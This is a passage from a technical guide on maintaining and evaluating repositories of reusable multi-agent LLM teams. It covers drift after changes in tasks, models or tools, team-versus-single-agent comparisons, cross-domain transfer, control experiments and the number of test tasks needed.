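1. Merge near-copies, keep the version with the best evidence and add up their records. *MemHarness* (2026) skips a new memory if its similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.85, but applies the rule to shopping tasks and not to household ones, so the threshold needs testing. For teams, the comparison should cover roles, handoffs and stopping rules, because the portal and billing upgrades would look like duplicates by their wording.
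2. Remove teams whose work another team has done equally well in fresh runs. If several qualify, start with the one that saves the fewest tokens.
3. Remove teams that do worse than a freshly designed team on the same kind of task, but only if a test or a person judged the results. A model's verdicts aren't reliable enough for this step.

A builder should suspend a stored team before deleting it. DiscernMem keeps inactive rules and their histories but leaves them out of retrieval. A builder who does the same with teams can restore one if results on its kind of task get worse.

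Low usage alone doesn't justify deleting the only team for a kind of task (such as team 4), a team that does seasonal work (such as a year-end tax report), or a warning drawn from a failure. A warning about currency rounding may apply to only two jobs a year, but without it those jobs could send out wrong invoices.

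## When tasks, models or tools change

The team that upgraded the customer portal can become a poor choice even if nobody edits its record. The company might finish its migrations, replace the test tool the team relies on, or switch to a backbone model that can do the whole upgrade alone. All three are forms of drift, meaning change over time that makes stored cases less reliable, but they appear differently in a system's logs.

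| What changes | Example | What happens in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of tasks | Migrations stop, and most requests now concern server faults | Fewer requests have a close match in the repository |
| Something the team depends on | A new version of the test tool reports failures in another format, or the agents run on a new backbone model | Matches are as close as before, but more runs fail |
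| The need for a team | A new model reads the release notes, edits the code and runs the tests by itself | Runs keep succeeding but cost more than they need to |

A company can easily miss that it no longer needs a team of agents. Suppose the portal team's success rate rises from 80 to 85 percent after the company adopts a new model. If a single agent on the same model also succeeds 85 percent of the time, using a quarter of the tokens, the company no longer needs the team. It can't learn this from the repository, which shows the team's improvement but has no record of the single agent.

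### How older systems noticed outdated cases

David Wilson's doctoral thesis, *Case-Base Maintenance: The Husbandry of Experience* (2001), proposes treating a drop in either of Leake and Wilson's two regularity measures as a warning. If problem-distribution regularity falls, new requests no longer resemble the stored ones. If problem-solution regularity falls, close matches are no longer useful, for instance because road closures have blocked a planner's stored routes. Neither measure can show that a team has become unnecessary, because both compare a stored case only with new problems and other stored cases.

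The thesis also recommends watching the trend, not just the current level. A low level may mean that the similarity measure never worked well, but a fall from a good level must come from a change in the problems or the environment.

One of Wilson's examples is CBMatrix, a program that recommended data structures for large scientific calculations, based on what had run fastest before. When a scientist bought a new computer, some of the old advice became wrong. CBMatrix compared its predicted speeds with the actual speeds. It ignored isolated differences, since other jobs on the machine could cause them, but installed a correction when it found a consistent trend. If its predictions had been 20 percent too low, it raised each old case's prediction when it retrieved the case. The stored cases didn't change, so a maintainer could later remove a bad correction without repairing them.

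Wilson tested the same idea on the program that predicted college tuition during simulated inflation. The program added up its percentage errors, which roughly cancel if they are random. If the total stayed high, it fitted a line to the errors and used the line to correct the cases it retrieved. In the representative trial, this correction reduced the average error from 18 to 14 percent, whether or not the colleges resembled each other. When the colleges were chosen at random, the correction worked better than storing new cases. With similar colleges, storing new cases worked slightly better, and using both methods reduced the error to 12 percent.

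Inflation is an easy kind of drift to correct because it moves every price in the same direction. A new test tool might break ten stored teams and not affect the rest, so no single correction would fit them all. After a model change, a builder could apply a single correction to the token costs recorded for old teams, but not to a handoff rule that depends on the old tool's output.

People can find outdated cases more easily if each record identifies what the case relied on. Watson (2001), in *A Case Study of Maintenance of a Commercially Fielded Case-Based Reasoning System*, describes Cool Air, which helped about 100 sales engineers at an Australian company specify heating and air-conditioning installations. The case base grew from about 10,000 installations to 19,791 in two years, and some came to refer to discontinued equipment. Staff could find those with a database query and archive them.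 They also had to remove the equipment from the hierarchy of product types that the search used. The designers hadn't anticipated this step, which required a programmer's knowledge.

Outdated working practices were harder to deal with. The cases had no field for the method an engineer had used, so this information was either in supporting files or missing. Watson reports that the company never solved this problem. A repository of teams will have the same problem if its records omit the backbone model and tool versions, because nobody will be able to search for the teams affected by a change. The search system also needs maintenance. For example, replacing the text encoder means recomputing the embedding of every stored task.

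Old cases can also become useful again. Wilson's thesis describes a method by Marcos Salganicoff that deactivates old examples when similar new ones arrive and reactivates those that agree with later data. The thesis also charts a year of visits to Indiana University's web pages. Students read the pages on academic requirements heavily in the autumn and seldom in the summer. A system that treated the summer drop as drift and deleted the cases about those pages would have lost them just before the students returned.

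### When the mix of tasks changes

Xiong and colleagues tested how their health-records and driving agents handled a change in the mix of tasks. They clustered each agent's test tasks into three groups of similar tasks, then ran the groups one after another. The groups averaged about 800 questions for the health-records agent (2,392 in total) and about 700 tasks for the driving agent (2,000 in total).

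Xiong and colleagues describe the performance gap between the run where tasks changed and a run with unsorted tasks as generally small, which suggests that stored cases do not quickly lose their value when the work changes. The driving agent even did better when tasks changed, provided the system admitted only correct cases and deleted nothing. The health-records agent did better when the system deleted both records with poor past results and records that few recent tasks had used than when it deleted only those with poor results. Xiong and colleagues suggest that regularly removing unused records can keep performance steadier when tasks change.

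The test was mild in several ways:

- The agents kept the same job, and the old answers stayed correct. Only the order of the tasks changed.
- The system kept learning throughout, with known answers to check each new case, so it could restock its memory early in each group.
- The driving agent's first 180 cases were a random sample of its training data, so they probably covered all three groups from the start.
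- Sorting puts similar tasks next to each other, which makes it easier to find a close match.

A builder can make the test harder by measuring success on only the first 50 tasks after each change, before the store reflects it. A second run with a frozen store would show how much updating the store contributes to success.

Meta-Team seems to contradict this result, because it did worse on a new kind of task after practising on others. The results may differ because of how much old experience reached the agents. Xiong and colleagues' agents saw only the one to four nearest records, so most cases from an earlier group stayed out of the prompt. Meta-Team carried its inherited rules and organisation into every new task. If so, a change in the mix of tasks does less harm to a repository that can leave old teams unused than to a single team that applies everything it has learned to each task.

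### When the agents get a new model

Cao and colleagues tested whether EvoTeam's stored teams and rules still work when the backbone model changes. They built one library with GPT-5.6-Luna and another with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then ran each library with both models. The plain team in the table had no stored experience. The two coding sets measure adding features and restructuring code.

| Test set | Model running the team | Plain team | Library built with the same model | Library built with the other model |
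|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | GPT-5.6-Luna | 72.00 | 78.00 | 77.00 |
| GAIA | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 58.00 | 80.00 | 76.00 |
| New features | GPT-5.6-Luna | 61.71 | 67.32 | 65.28 |
| New features | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.32 | 68.93 | 68.30 |
| Restructuring | GPT-5.6-Luna | 61.49 | 66.23 | 66.15 |
| Restructuring | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.15 | 68.16 | 67.35 |

The library built with the other model always beat the plain team and never scored more than 4 points below the library built with the same model. A builder who changes models therefore has no reason to throw the library away.

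However, teams scored lower with the other model's library than with their own model's in all six comparisons, by 1.4 points on average. That difference is small relative to the total scores but larger relative to the gain from using a library. When GPT-5.6-Luna added features, for instance, its own library added 5.6 points to the plain team's score, while the other model's added 3.6. Across the six comparisons, the other model's library kept between 64 and 98 percent of the gain.

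This was also a mild change, since both models are recent and the tools and benchmarks stayed the same. It is little evidence of what would happen after an upgrade to a much stronger model, when following rules written to prevent the old model's mistakes might become useless work. EvoTeam's rules are also plain instructions about who should tell whom what, which any capable model can follow. Records that contain exact tool calls, such as LEGOMem's, would probably become less useful than these rules if a tool's commands changed. Cao and colleagues didn't test such a change, which matters because a company's tools may change as often as its models.

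### Keeping descriptions of agents up to date

A team pattern often refers to agents by what they can do, and those descriptions go out of date as well. *FlyRoute* (Li, Zhou and Wu, 2026) describes a router, a component that sends each question to the most suitable agent. It serves developers who ask about cloud services, AI chips, server hardware and a mobile operating system, with one expert agent for each subject. An agent's developers often change its prompt, tools or model without updating its description, so FlyRoute builds the description from the agent's work.

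1. An agent starts with a short description by its developer and five example questions.
2. For each new question, the router reads the agents' descriptions and the most similar past questions that each agent answered well, then picks an agent. It may also send the question to up to two others to learn more about them.
3. A model scores each answer from 0 to 1. Answers that score at least 0.7 go into that agent's store of successes.
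4. After every 20 new successes, a model rewrites the agent's description to match what it has done.

Li and colleagues measured how often the router picked the right agent for 1,298 held-out questions. With only the developers' descriptions, it was right 72.57 percent of the time. The five examples per agent raised accuracy to 78.04 percent. It reached 84.05 percent after 500 questions and 89.83 percent after all 7,211. The largest gain was on server hardware, where accuracy rose from 37.41 percent with descriptions alone to 81.29 percent.

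Most of the gain came from the stored examples. Accuracy was still 89.29 percent without the rewritten descriptions, a difference of about seven questions, and 88.44 percent without the model that scored the answers.

These results show that a record of what an agent has done describes it better than its developer's summary. They don't show that FlyRoute copes with drift, because the agents hardly changed during the experiment, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Its rule for trying out agents might even get in the way. FlyRoute measures its uncertainty about agent $a_i$ by

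$$U(a_i) = \frac{1}{1 + |E_i|^{0.5}}$$

where $|E_i|$ is the number of successes in the agent's store. It multiplies this by a score for how relevant the question is to the agent, slightly favouring questions that aren't near-copies of old ones:

$$V(q, a_i) = U(a_i) \cdot R(q, a_i) \cdot (1 + 0.5\,(1 - R(q, a_i)))$$

Here $R$ is the similarity, between 0 and 1, of question $q$ to the agent's past questions. The router tries agents whose $V$ is at least 0.06, or those with the highest $V$ if none reaches 0.06.

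An agent with 5 successes has an uncertainty of 0.31, and one with 1,000 has 0.03. If a developer removes a tool from the experienced agent, its abilities change but its uncertainty stays at 0.03, because the formula counts old successes as if they were current. With more than about 245 successes, $V$ can't reach 0.06 for any question. The agent's profile also leaves out its new failures, because it stores only successes. A builder could fix both problems by counting only the results since the agent's last change and storing failures.

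To test this, an evaluator could remove a tool from one agent halfway through the stream of questions and count the questions the router misdirects before it adjusts.

### When one agent is enough

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison of teams with single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the agents, and in a decentralised team, they debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to each other. Two benchmarks each lacked results for one model, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and setup. The tools and prompts were the same throughout, and the single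 agent could take more steps to make up for working alone.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, and the relative change from a single agent to the worst and best kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Change, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9 | 63.1 | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7 | −35% to +9% |
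| WorkBench (office work) | 62.9 | 66.4 | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | 51.1 | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in a game) | 56.8 | 34.6 | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams performed almost the same as single agents (−0.3 percent), but the effect depended on whether the work divided naturally. For a financial question, one agent could study company filings while others studied the news and the effects on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and spent its budget on messages. That budget averaged only about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task, so the results may underestimate teams that do long jobs with far larger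 budgets.

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to these results and derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If this held generally, each better model would push more kinds of work past that threshold, and stored teams would help with fewer and fewer of them.

The statistical support for the threshold is weak. The threshold depends on a term in the equation that measures how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent improves. That term was significant at first ($p = 0.004$), but not after Kim and colleagues allowed for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks ($p = 0.105$). They say the threshold finding survives, but the term that stayed significant measures a different effect, which is that every system scores higher on tasks that a single agent finds easy.

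They also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 solved 45 percent of problems alone and 48 percent in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36 to 50 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48. The strongest single agent gained the least, as the rule predicts, although three models on one benchmark aren't much evidence. The equation had correctly predicted the best design in 87 percent of held-out cases among the older models. For the three newer models, it predicted that a hybrid team would be best each time, and it was wrong each time. This suggests that a rule for choosing teams can become outdated when the models change.

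Results from 2026 fit the threshold poorly. In Cao and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.6-Luna, a single agent averaged 47.10 over six sets of tasks and a plain team averaged 52.08. The table shows the four sets scored by success rate.

| Test set | Single agent | Plain team | Did the 45 percent rule predict the direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 64.00 | 72.00 | No |
| LOCA-Bench (simulated applications) | 37.50 | 49.17 | Yes |
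| BeyondSWE, work across code repositories | 37.22 | 38.33 | Yes |
| BeyondSWE, dependency migration | 34.81 | 29.75 | No |

On dependency migration, the kind of work the portal team did, a team without stored experience solved about eight fewer of the 158 tasks than a single agent. EvoTeam, which had learned from a mixture of benchmarks, scored 40.51 on the same tasks and beat the single agent. But the single agent had no stored experience, so an evaluator should give it the same past runs before crediting the team's organisation for the higher score.

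Together with the earlier finding that MASFly did no better than a single agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, these results suggest that teams can still help, but that it isn't safe to assume they will. Whether they do depends on the kind of work and the model, and no published threshold replaces comparing a team with a single agent directly. Running the same stored teams on several generations of one company's models would better test whether the need for teams disappears as models improve.

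### What to run after a change

Wilson and Leake distinguish maintenance that reacts to failures from maintenance that prepares for a known change, such as adding help-desk cases before a product launch. A builder can prepare for a planned model upgrade but can respond to a supplier's unannounced change to a tool only after it affects the results, so a system needs both kinds of maintenance.

1. **Record versions.** As well as the date and the model and tool versions, each case needs the versions of the agent instructions and the judge, and any outside facts that the team relied on, such as the rule for rounding currency.
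2. **Watch for sudden failures.** If a team normally succeeds 80 percent of the time, it has only about a 1 percent chance of 11 or fewer successes in 20 runs. With 100 teams to watch, one such alarm per round will be chance, so the next step should be a few more runs and not a deletion.
3. **Rerun a sample before switching models or tools.** Start with the teams that do the most work or whose mistakes cost the most. Run the stored team and a single agent on the same recent tasks, both with the new model or tool. Let the single agent read the same past cases.
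4. **Keep the judge fixed.** If the judge also changes, have the old and new judges score the same runs. Otherwise a stricter judge can look like a worse team.
5. **Suspend teams that no longer win.** If the single agent does as well for less, use it by default and keep the team's record in case the company goes back to the old model.

A check on one kind of work might use 50 tasks. Suppose a team run takes 100,000 tokens and a single-agent run takes 28,000, roughly the figures in Huang and colleagues' tests. The check then takes

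$$50 \times (100{,}000 + 28{,}000) = 6.4 \text{ million tokens}$$

At an assumed price of \$3 per million tokens, the check costs about \$19. If the single agent proves good enough, each later run saves 72,000 tokens, so the check pays for itself after 89 runs. Checking eight kinds of work would cost about \$154.

Human judgement costs much more. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each of the 100 results and earns \$80 an hour, the review costs about \$1,330. Recovering that through token savings alone would take more than 6,000 runs. If a program can compare the two sets of invoices, the engineer can skip tasks on which the team and the single agent produce identical invoices, since those tasks can't show which is better. If the invoices differ on ten tasks, reviewing the remaining 20 results costs about \$270.

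Fifty tasks are enough to detect only large differences between two systems. If only one of them succeeds on ten of the 50 tasks, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 12 percentage points. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 300 tasks. Kim and colleagues had only 20 tasks per combination on two of their benchmarks, so even a single success rate had a margin of error of about 20 points.

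A tie on 50 tasks is enough to switch documentation to the cheaper single agent, because mistakes there are easy to correct. A serious rise in wrong invoices could go unnoticed within a 12-point margin, so the company should keep the team running for billing while it collects more comparisons, since the extra 72,000 tokens per job cost about 22 cents.

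## Testing whether reuse helps on unfamiliar tasks

Suppose the company runs last month's requests with and without its repository of stored teams, and the runs with the repository succeed more often. Most of those requests were library upgrades, as are most of the stored cases, so the company still doesn't know how the repository affects a new kind of request, such as one for a tool that predicts which customers will pay late.

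A repository over-fits when it improves results on tasks like the stored ones but not on other tasks. If reusing stored teams makes results on those other tasks worse, the system would do better to return no stored team for them.

### How an average hides over-fitting

Suppose that without a repository the system succeeds on 70 percent of tasks, familiar or not. Stored teams raise this to 76 percent on familiar tasks and lower it to 50 percent on unfamiliar ones. If 90 percent of the test tasks are familiar, overall success is $0.9 \times 76 + 0.1 \times 50 = 73.4$ percent, and the repository looks useful. If half of next year's work is unfamiliar, overall success falls to 63 percent.

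In general, if stored teams add $g$ points on familiar tasks and cost $l$ points on unfamiliar ones, and a share $u$ of the work is unfamiliar, overall success changes by

$$(1-u)\,g - u\,l$$

The repository does harm once $u$ exceeds $g/(g+l)$, which is 23 percent in this example.

Held-out tasks don't show whether reuse helps on unfamiliar tasks if they come from the same source as the stored ones. In the EvoTeam experiments, Cao and colleagues trained on 16 LOCA-Bench tasks and tested on 240 others with different data and longer or shorter records, but both sets covered the same eight types of job.

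### Moving a team to another domain

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) tests this more directly by building teams for one domain and running them unchanged in five others. It uses two methods that design a team from examples without changing the backbone model. AFlow starts with one simple instruction and adds steps that raise the score. AgentDropout takes a densely connected team, whose roles a separate method has already picked, and removes agents and links that contribute little.

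AFlow learned from up to 100 tasks in a domain and AgentDropout from up to 60. The table gives AgentDropout's scores in percent, averaged over three runs, with GPT-oss-20B as the underlying model. Bold marks teams working in their own domain. The "several documents" questions require facts from more than one text, and the common-sense questions have true-or-false answers.

| Team built for | Legal | Detective | Several documents | Science | Mathematics | Common sense |
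|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | **63.5** | 44.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Detective | 53.4 | **47.9** | 53.8 | 35.8 | 54.4 | 19.5 |
| Several documents | 63.2 | 49.0 | **58.4** | 40.1 | 65.4 | 73.8 |
| Science | 61.8 | 34.2 | 54.9 | **38.9** | 62.8 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics | 62.2 | 47.2 | 57.5 | 36.9 | **63.8** | 75.1 |
| Common sense | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | **72.5** |
| All six domains | 60.2 | 46.7 | 52.9 | 41.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |

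The table should be read down the columns, because each column shows how different teams scored on the same questions. So and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing the legal team's 63.5 percent on legal questions with its average of 55.8 percent elsewhere, but those scores come from different questions. The legal team's 41.8 percent on science looks poor next to 63.5, yet it is the highest score in the science column.

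When tested on the same domain, teams built for that domain averaged 57.5 percent, and teams from other domains averaged 46.2 percent. The common-sense team accounts for about 63 percent of that gap. It had learned to answer true or false, and it couldn't produce valid answers to questions that needed a number or a choice from a list. Rewriting the answer format before each run might have avoided much of the loss.

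In four of the six domains, at least one team built for another domain beat the team built for that one. The best of five outside teams will sometimes win by luck, so this doesn't show that experience from other domains is better. But teams had only a small advantage on their own domain in most cases. The advantage was smaller still with AFlow, whose teams averaged 52.9 percent on their own domains and 49.1 percent on others. On science, all five AFlow teams built for other domains beat the one built for science. AFlow's legal and detective teams had very plain prompts, which So and colleagues think may explain why they transferred well.

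Learning from a mixture of domains doesn't reliably solve the problem. With GPT-oss-20B as the underlying model, the mixed AgentDropout team averaged 56.8 percent, almost as much as six specialised teams, but with Qwen3-30B-A3B it scored below 15 percent in four of the six domains. Learning from more tasks in a single domain didn't reliably help either. When AgentDropout learned from 200 tasks instead of 60, average scores in other domains rose by about one point for two of the six teams and fell by 0.5 to 4.3 points for the other four.

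This is a harsh test of reuse, because the system had only one team and had to use it unchanged. A system that retrieves and adapts past cases may do better. For example, Memento's case memory raised scores on three question sets, even though none of its cases came from them.

### Correct answers from teams that had stopped cooperating

So and colleagues also had a model classify the failures in 100 logs from transferred teams, and 59 percent concerned roles or communication. In one log, an agent that was supposed to extract legal text tried to do a physics calculation. In another, a validator ignored the answer it was meant to check and solved the problem again. The breakdown covers only transferred teams, so it doesn't show how often the same failures occur when teams work on the kind of task they were built for.

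They then defined two measures for the AgentDropout teams. Role alignment is high when an agent's output resembles its role description and differs from the other agents' outputs:

$$R_i = \cos(p_i, y_i)\,(1 - \bar{c}_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of agent $i$'s role description and output, and $\bar{c}_i$ is the average similarity of its output to the others'. Connection significance measures whether messages helped:

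$$O_i = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_{i,\ell}\, s_{i,\ell}$$

The weight $\alpha_{i,\ell}$ increases with how closely the agent's output resembles message $\ell$, relative to the agent's other inputs. A model classifies the message as useful ($s_{i,\ell} = +1$) or not useful ($s_{i,\ell} = -1$).

The legal team had the best science score, but its role alignment on science questions was only 22 percent of its level on legal questions. Its connection significance was negative in four of the five other domains. This is what So and colleagues call illusory coordination, where the answers are right because the backbone model is capable and the team contributes little.

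Neither measure is good enough to use as a warning sign, though the idea is plausible. Their correlations with correct answers were between about −0.10 and 0.12. Role alignment also falls when agents agree on a correct answer, because their outputs become more alike. All six specialised teams, including the one built for the several-documents questions, had their lowest role alignment on those questions. Comparing the teams with a single agent would better test whether the team matters, but the transfer tables don't include one.

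Swapping parts between teams gave clearer results. Teams lost 1.2 points on average when only their links came from another domain, and 13.0 when only their roles did. Links from another domain did more harm on the several-documents set, where they lowered scores by 5.4 points, probably because agents there depend more on what others have found.

These results cast doubt on the idea that roles are safer to reuse than handoffs. However, AgentDropout's links determine only who reads whose output, not what to check or when to stop. The borrowed roles probably also included the true-or-false answer format.

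### Learning from several kinds of work at once

A company's repository usually contains several kinds of work, and lessons from one kind can also interfere with another. Cao and colleagues compared learning from each benchmark separately with learning from all of them together. Besides EvoTeam and Meta-Team, they tested Skill-MAS, which keeps one general guide to dividing tasks and designing teams, and ReCreate, which revises a shared set of prompts, tools and memories. The table gives average scores over six test sets and the changes on two of them.

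| System | Separate learning | Mixed learning | Change on GAIA | Change on LOCA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-MAS | 49.17 | 41.30 | −12.67 | −22.08 |
| ReCreate | 47.94 | 49.42 | +6.33 | −5.84 |
| Meta-Team | 58.30 | 55.55 | −6.00 | −11.25 |
| EvoTeam | 58.85 | 59.58 | −1.00 | +3.33 |

After mixed learning, Skill-MAS did worse than a single agent with no experience, which averaged 47.10. Meta-Team's loss came almost entirely from GAIA and LOCA-Bench, while its four coding scores barely changed. On LOCA-Bench, it solved 27 fewer of the 240 tasks. This loss is consistent with its poorer results on unfamiliar kinds of tasks after learning from other kinds.

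EvoTeam's score rose slightly overall but fell slightly on GAIA and on both sets that involve adding features or restructuring code. Its largest gain was on dependency migration, from 36.71 to 40.51, or about six more tasks out of 158.

Sharing alone can't explain the losses, because ReCreate keeps one shared set of prompts and tools and also gained from the mixture. The losses therefore don't show that a system should keep separate rules for each kind of team, as EvoTeam does. ReCreate's gain isn't enough to show that reuse helps, because a plain team with no experience averaged 52.08, higher than either ReCreate or Skill-MAS under either kind of learning.

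All four systems saw the mixed tasks in the same shuffled order, so another order might have changed the ranking. Because the test tasks came from the benchmarks used for learning, the experiment measures interference between familiar kinds of work. To test unfamiliar work, Cao and colleagues could leave one benchmark out of the mixture and test on it.

### Carrying general lessons to a new benchmark

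MANTA stores advice instead of teams, which should make over-fitting less likely. Across five benchmarks, Huang and colleagues report an average of 74.0 percent for MANTA, 68.2 for ADAS (a system that searches for one good agent design per benchmark) and 59.3 for a single agent. MANTA's lead over ADAS comes almost entirely from BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark on which MANTA scored 76.7 percent and ADAS 48.9. Without BrowseComp, they average 73.3 and 73.1. On WorkBench's office tasks, MANTA scored 43.3 percent, barely more than the single agent's 41.1, while ADAS scored 66.7.

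MANTA was also the only system to gain on average when Huang and colleagues transferred what each system had learned between PlanCraft and WorkBench. Its average gain was 3.3 points, or one task in 30. MANTA wrote its playbook from 30 runs, revising it every ten, and then they froze it. They also turned off repairs during the run, so any change in performance had to come from the team's initial design.

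MANTA gained as much from a playbook built on a different benchmark as from one built on the test benchmark. So there is no sign that the playbook over-fitted, but little sign that it helped. Although MANTA's score changed little after the transfer, ADAS still solved more WorkBench tasks, and the two tied on PlanCraft.

### Controls for a fair test

If a system with a repository beats one without, something other than the stored teams may explain the difference. Each control in the table tests one such explanation.

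| Control | How to run it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No repository | Design a fresh team for each task | The model would have done as well without a precedent |
| Random stored team | Replace the retrieved team with one picked at random | Any example would have helped, so retrieval adds nothing |
| One fixed good team | Use the same well-designed team for every task | The gain comes from having a sensible template |
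| Single agent, same budget | Let one agent spend as many tokens and read the same past runs | The gain comes from extra computation or from the records, without any need for a team |
| Shuffled task order | Rebuild the repository from the same tasks in several orders | The first few stored cases happened to be good ones |
| Results by distance | Group the test tasks by how close the nearest stored case is | Gains on near-repeats hide losses on other work |

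Rebuilding the repository matters because the same learning process can produce very different results. In an experiment by So and colleagues, AFlow built a mathematics team three times with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the teams scored 63.4, 27.0 and 62.2 percent on the same 555 questions. A builder who ran the process only once might have concluded that it worked well or that it failed, depending on the run.

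The distance groups shouldn't rely only on the retriever's similarity score. The billing upgrade is worded much like the portal upgrade but needs a different kind of check. An engineer can label a sample of tasks by the division of work they require, and the builder can see whether the two groupings match.

*CollabFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes most of these controls. It trains a model, called the director, to assemble a team for each task. The director doesn't look up old teams, so its scores are weak evidence about repositories, but the paper's comparisons are worth copying. Every setup had the same budget per task. The director trained on six datasets, and another six were held out. The table gives the average score on each group of datasets.

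| Setup | Familiar datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with tools | 69.3 | 56.1 |
| Teams from an untrained director | 71.3 | 61.3 |
| Random valid teams | 78.4 | 72.7 |
| A fixed team for each kind of task | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Teams from the trained director | 84.9 | 80.9 |

On the held-out datasets, the trained director beat a single agent by 24.7 points but beat the fixed teams by only 3.4. Good fixed teams therefore got over 80 percent of the gain, much as a single procedure did for MASFly on travel planning. Random teams beat the untrained director by 7 to 11 points, so training looks about twice as valuable when the trained director is compared with the untrained one as when it is compared with random teams.

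Each setup ran once, so the size of the trained director's lead over fixed teams is uncertain. That it leads at all is more certain, because it was ahead on all twelve datasets. The held-out datasets also aren't very unfamiliar, since each has a rough counterpart among the training datasets. For example, both groups include short programming problems.

The next table shows which controls the five studies used. "No" means that the paper reports no such test.

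| System | No stored experience | Random team | Fixed team | Single agent | Repeated building or varied order | Results by familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow and AgentDropout | No | No | No | No | Three rebuilds | By domain |
| EvoTeam | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with the same limits | No | No |
| MANTA | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with fewer tokens | No | One pair of benchmarks |
| WorkflowOps | Yes | No | Only in rival systems | No | No | No |
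| CollabFlow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same budget | No | Familiar and held-out datasets |

None of them grouped results by each task's distance from the nearest stored case. Grouping them this way is the most useful missing test for a repository, and it needs no extra runs.

### How many tasks a test needs

Even with good controls, a test can't reliably detect an effect smaller than the chance variation in its results. Cheng and colleagues ran WorkflowOps on 300 problems with and without its matrix of handoff frequencies. When agents worked one after another, the pass rate was 87.0 percent with the matrix (95 percent interval 83.0 to 90.7) and 82.5 percent without it (78.0 to 86.7). Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If the two sets of results were independent, that interval would run from about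 −1 to 10 percentage points, which includes zero.

Another result from the same experiment suggests even more caution. Raising the threshold for suggested links from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the score to 79.5 percent, below the score without a matrix. A higher threshold leaves fewer suggested links, so the score should have moved towards the score without a matrix, not fallen below it.

The threshold shouldn't affect the sequential mode, because the published algorithm uses it only when agents can work in parallel. If the code follows the algorithm, the four thresholds that Cheng and colleagues tried were four reruns of the same sequential system. They scored 82.5, 87.0, 85.5 and 79.5 percent, an average of 83.6, which is only about one point better than having no matrix. In the parallel mode, where the threshold applies, the strict setting scored 81.5 percent, compared with 84.0 percent for having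 no matrix.

A standard formula gives the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ when each version runs on its own set of tasks:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For 87.0 and 82.5 percent,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.113 + 0.144)}{0.045^2} \approx 1{,}000$$

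tasks for each version. With 300 each, a real difference of this size would go undetected about two times in three.

**Running both versions on the same tasks.** This is called pairing, and it usually reduces the number. Tasks that both versions solve, or that both fail, don't help to show which is better. What matters is the share $b$ that only one version solves and the share $c$ that only the other solves:

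$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(b + c)}{(b - c)^2}$$

The table applies this to a difference of 4.5 points.

| Tasks that only one version solves ($b + c$) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1,000 |
| 15% | 580 |
| 10% | 390 |
| 6% | 230 |

The top row shows what to expect if the two versions' successes on a task were independent. In practice, both versions tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hardest, so they disagree less often. Agents also vary between runs, which adds disagreements unrelated to the repository. Running each version several times per task averages out some of that variation. WorkflowOps used the same 300 problems throughout, so Cheng and colleagues could have made a paired comparison for the matrix, as they did against a rival system.

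**Repeated runs aren't extra tasks.** MANTA's main results come from 30 questions per benchmark, each run three times. A score of 74 percent would have a margin of error of about 16 points if each question always had the same outcome, because the repeats would add no information, and 9 points if every run were independent. The true margin lies somewhere between. The much smaller "±" values that Huang and colleagues report for MANTA measure how much scores varied when the same questions ran again, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of 30 questions.

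### A short protocol

1. **Create unfamiliar tasks.** Copy the repository and remove every team for one kind of work, such as server faults. Past requests of that kind, with known outcomes, then become unfamiliar test tasks. Also remove any general lessons drawn from those runs. Repeat this with another kind of work.
2. **Choose the familiar tasks.** Take recent requests that resemble the remaining cases, and make sure that none of them has its own record in the repository.
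3. **Set the smallest useful gain before running anything.** It should cover the cost of building, checking and maintaining the repository. Then use the paired formula to choose the number of tasks.
4. **Run five setups on the same tasks.** These are the normal system, no repository, a random stored team, one fixed good team, and a single agent with the same budget. Freeze the repository during the test, and use the same judge throughout, preferably a test or a person.
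5. **Rebuild the repository in at least three task orders.** If the results vary widely, more test tasks won't settle the question, because the uncertainty comes from how the repository was filled.
6. **Report familiar and unfamiliar tasks separately.** Within each group, show the results by distance from the nearest case.

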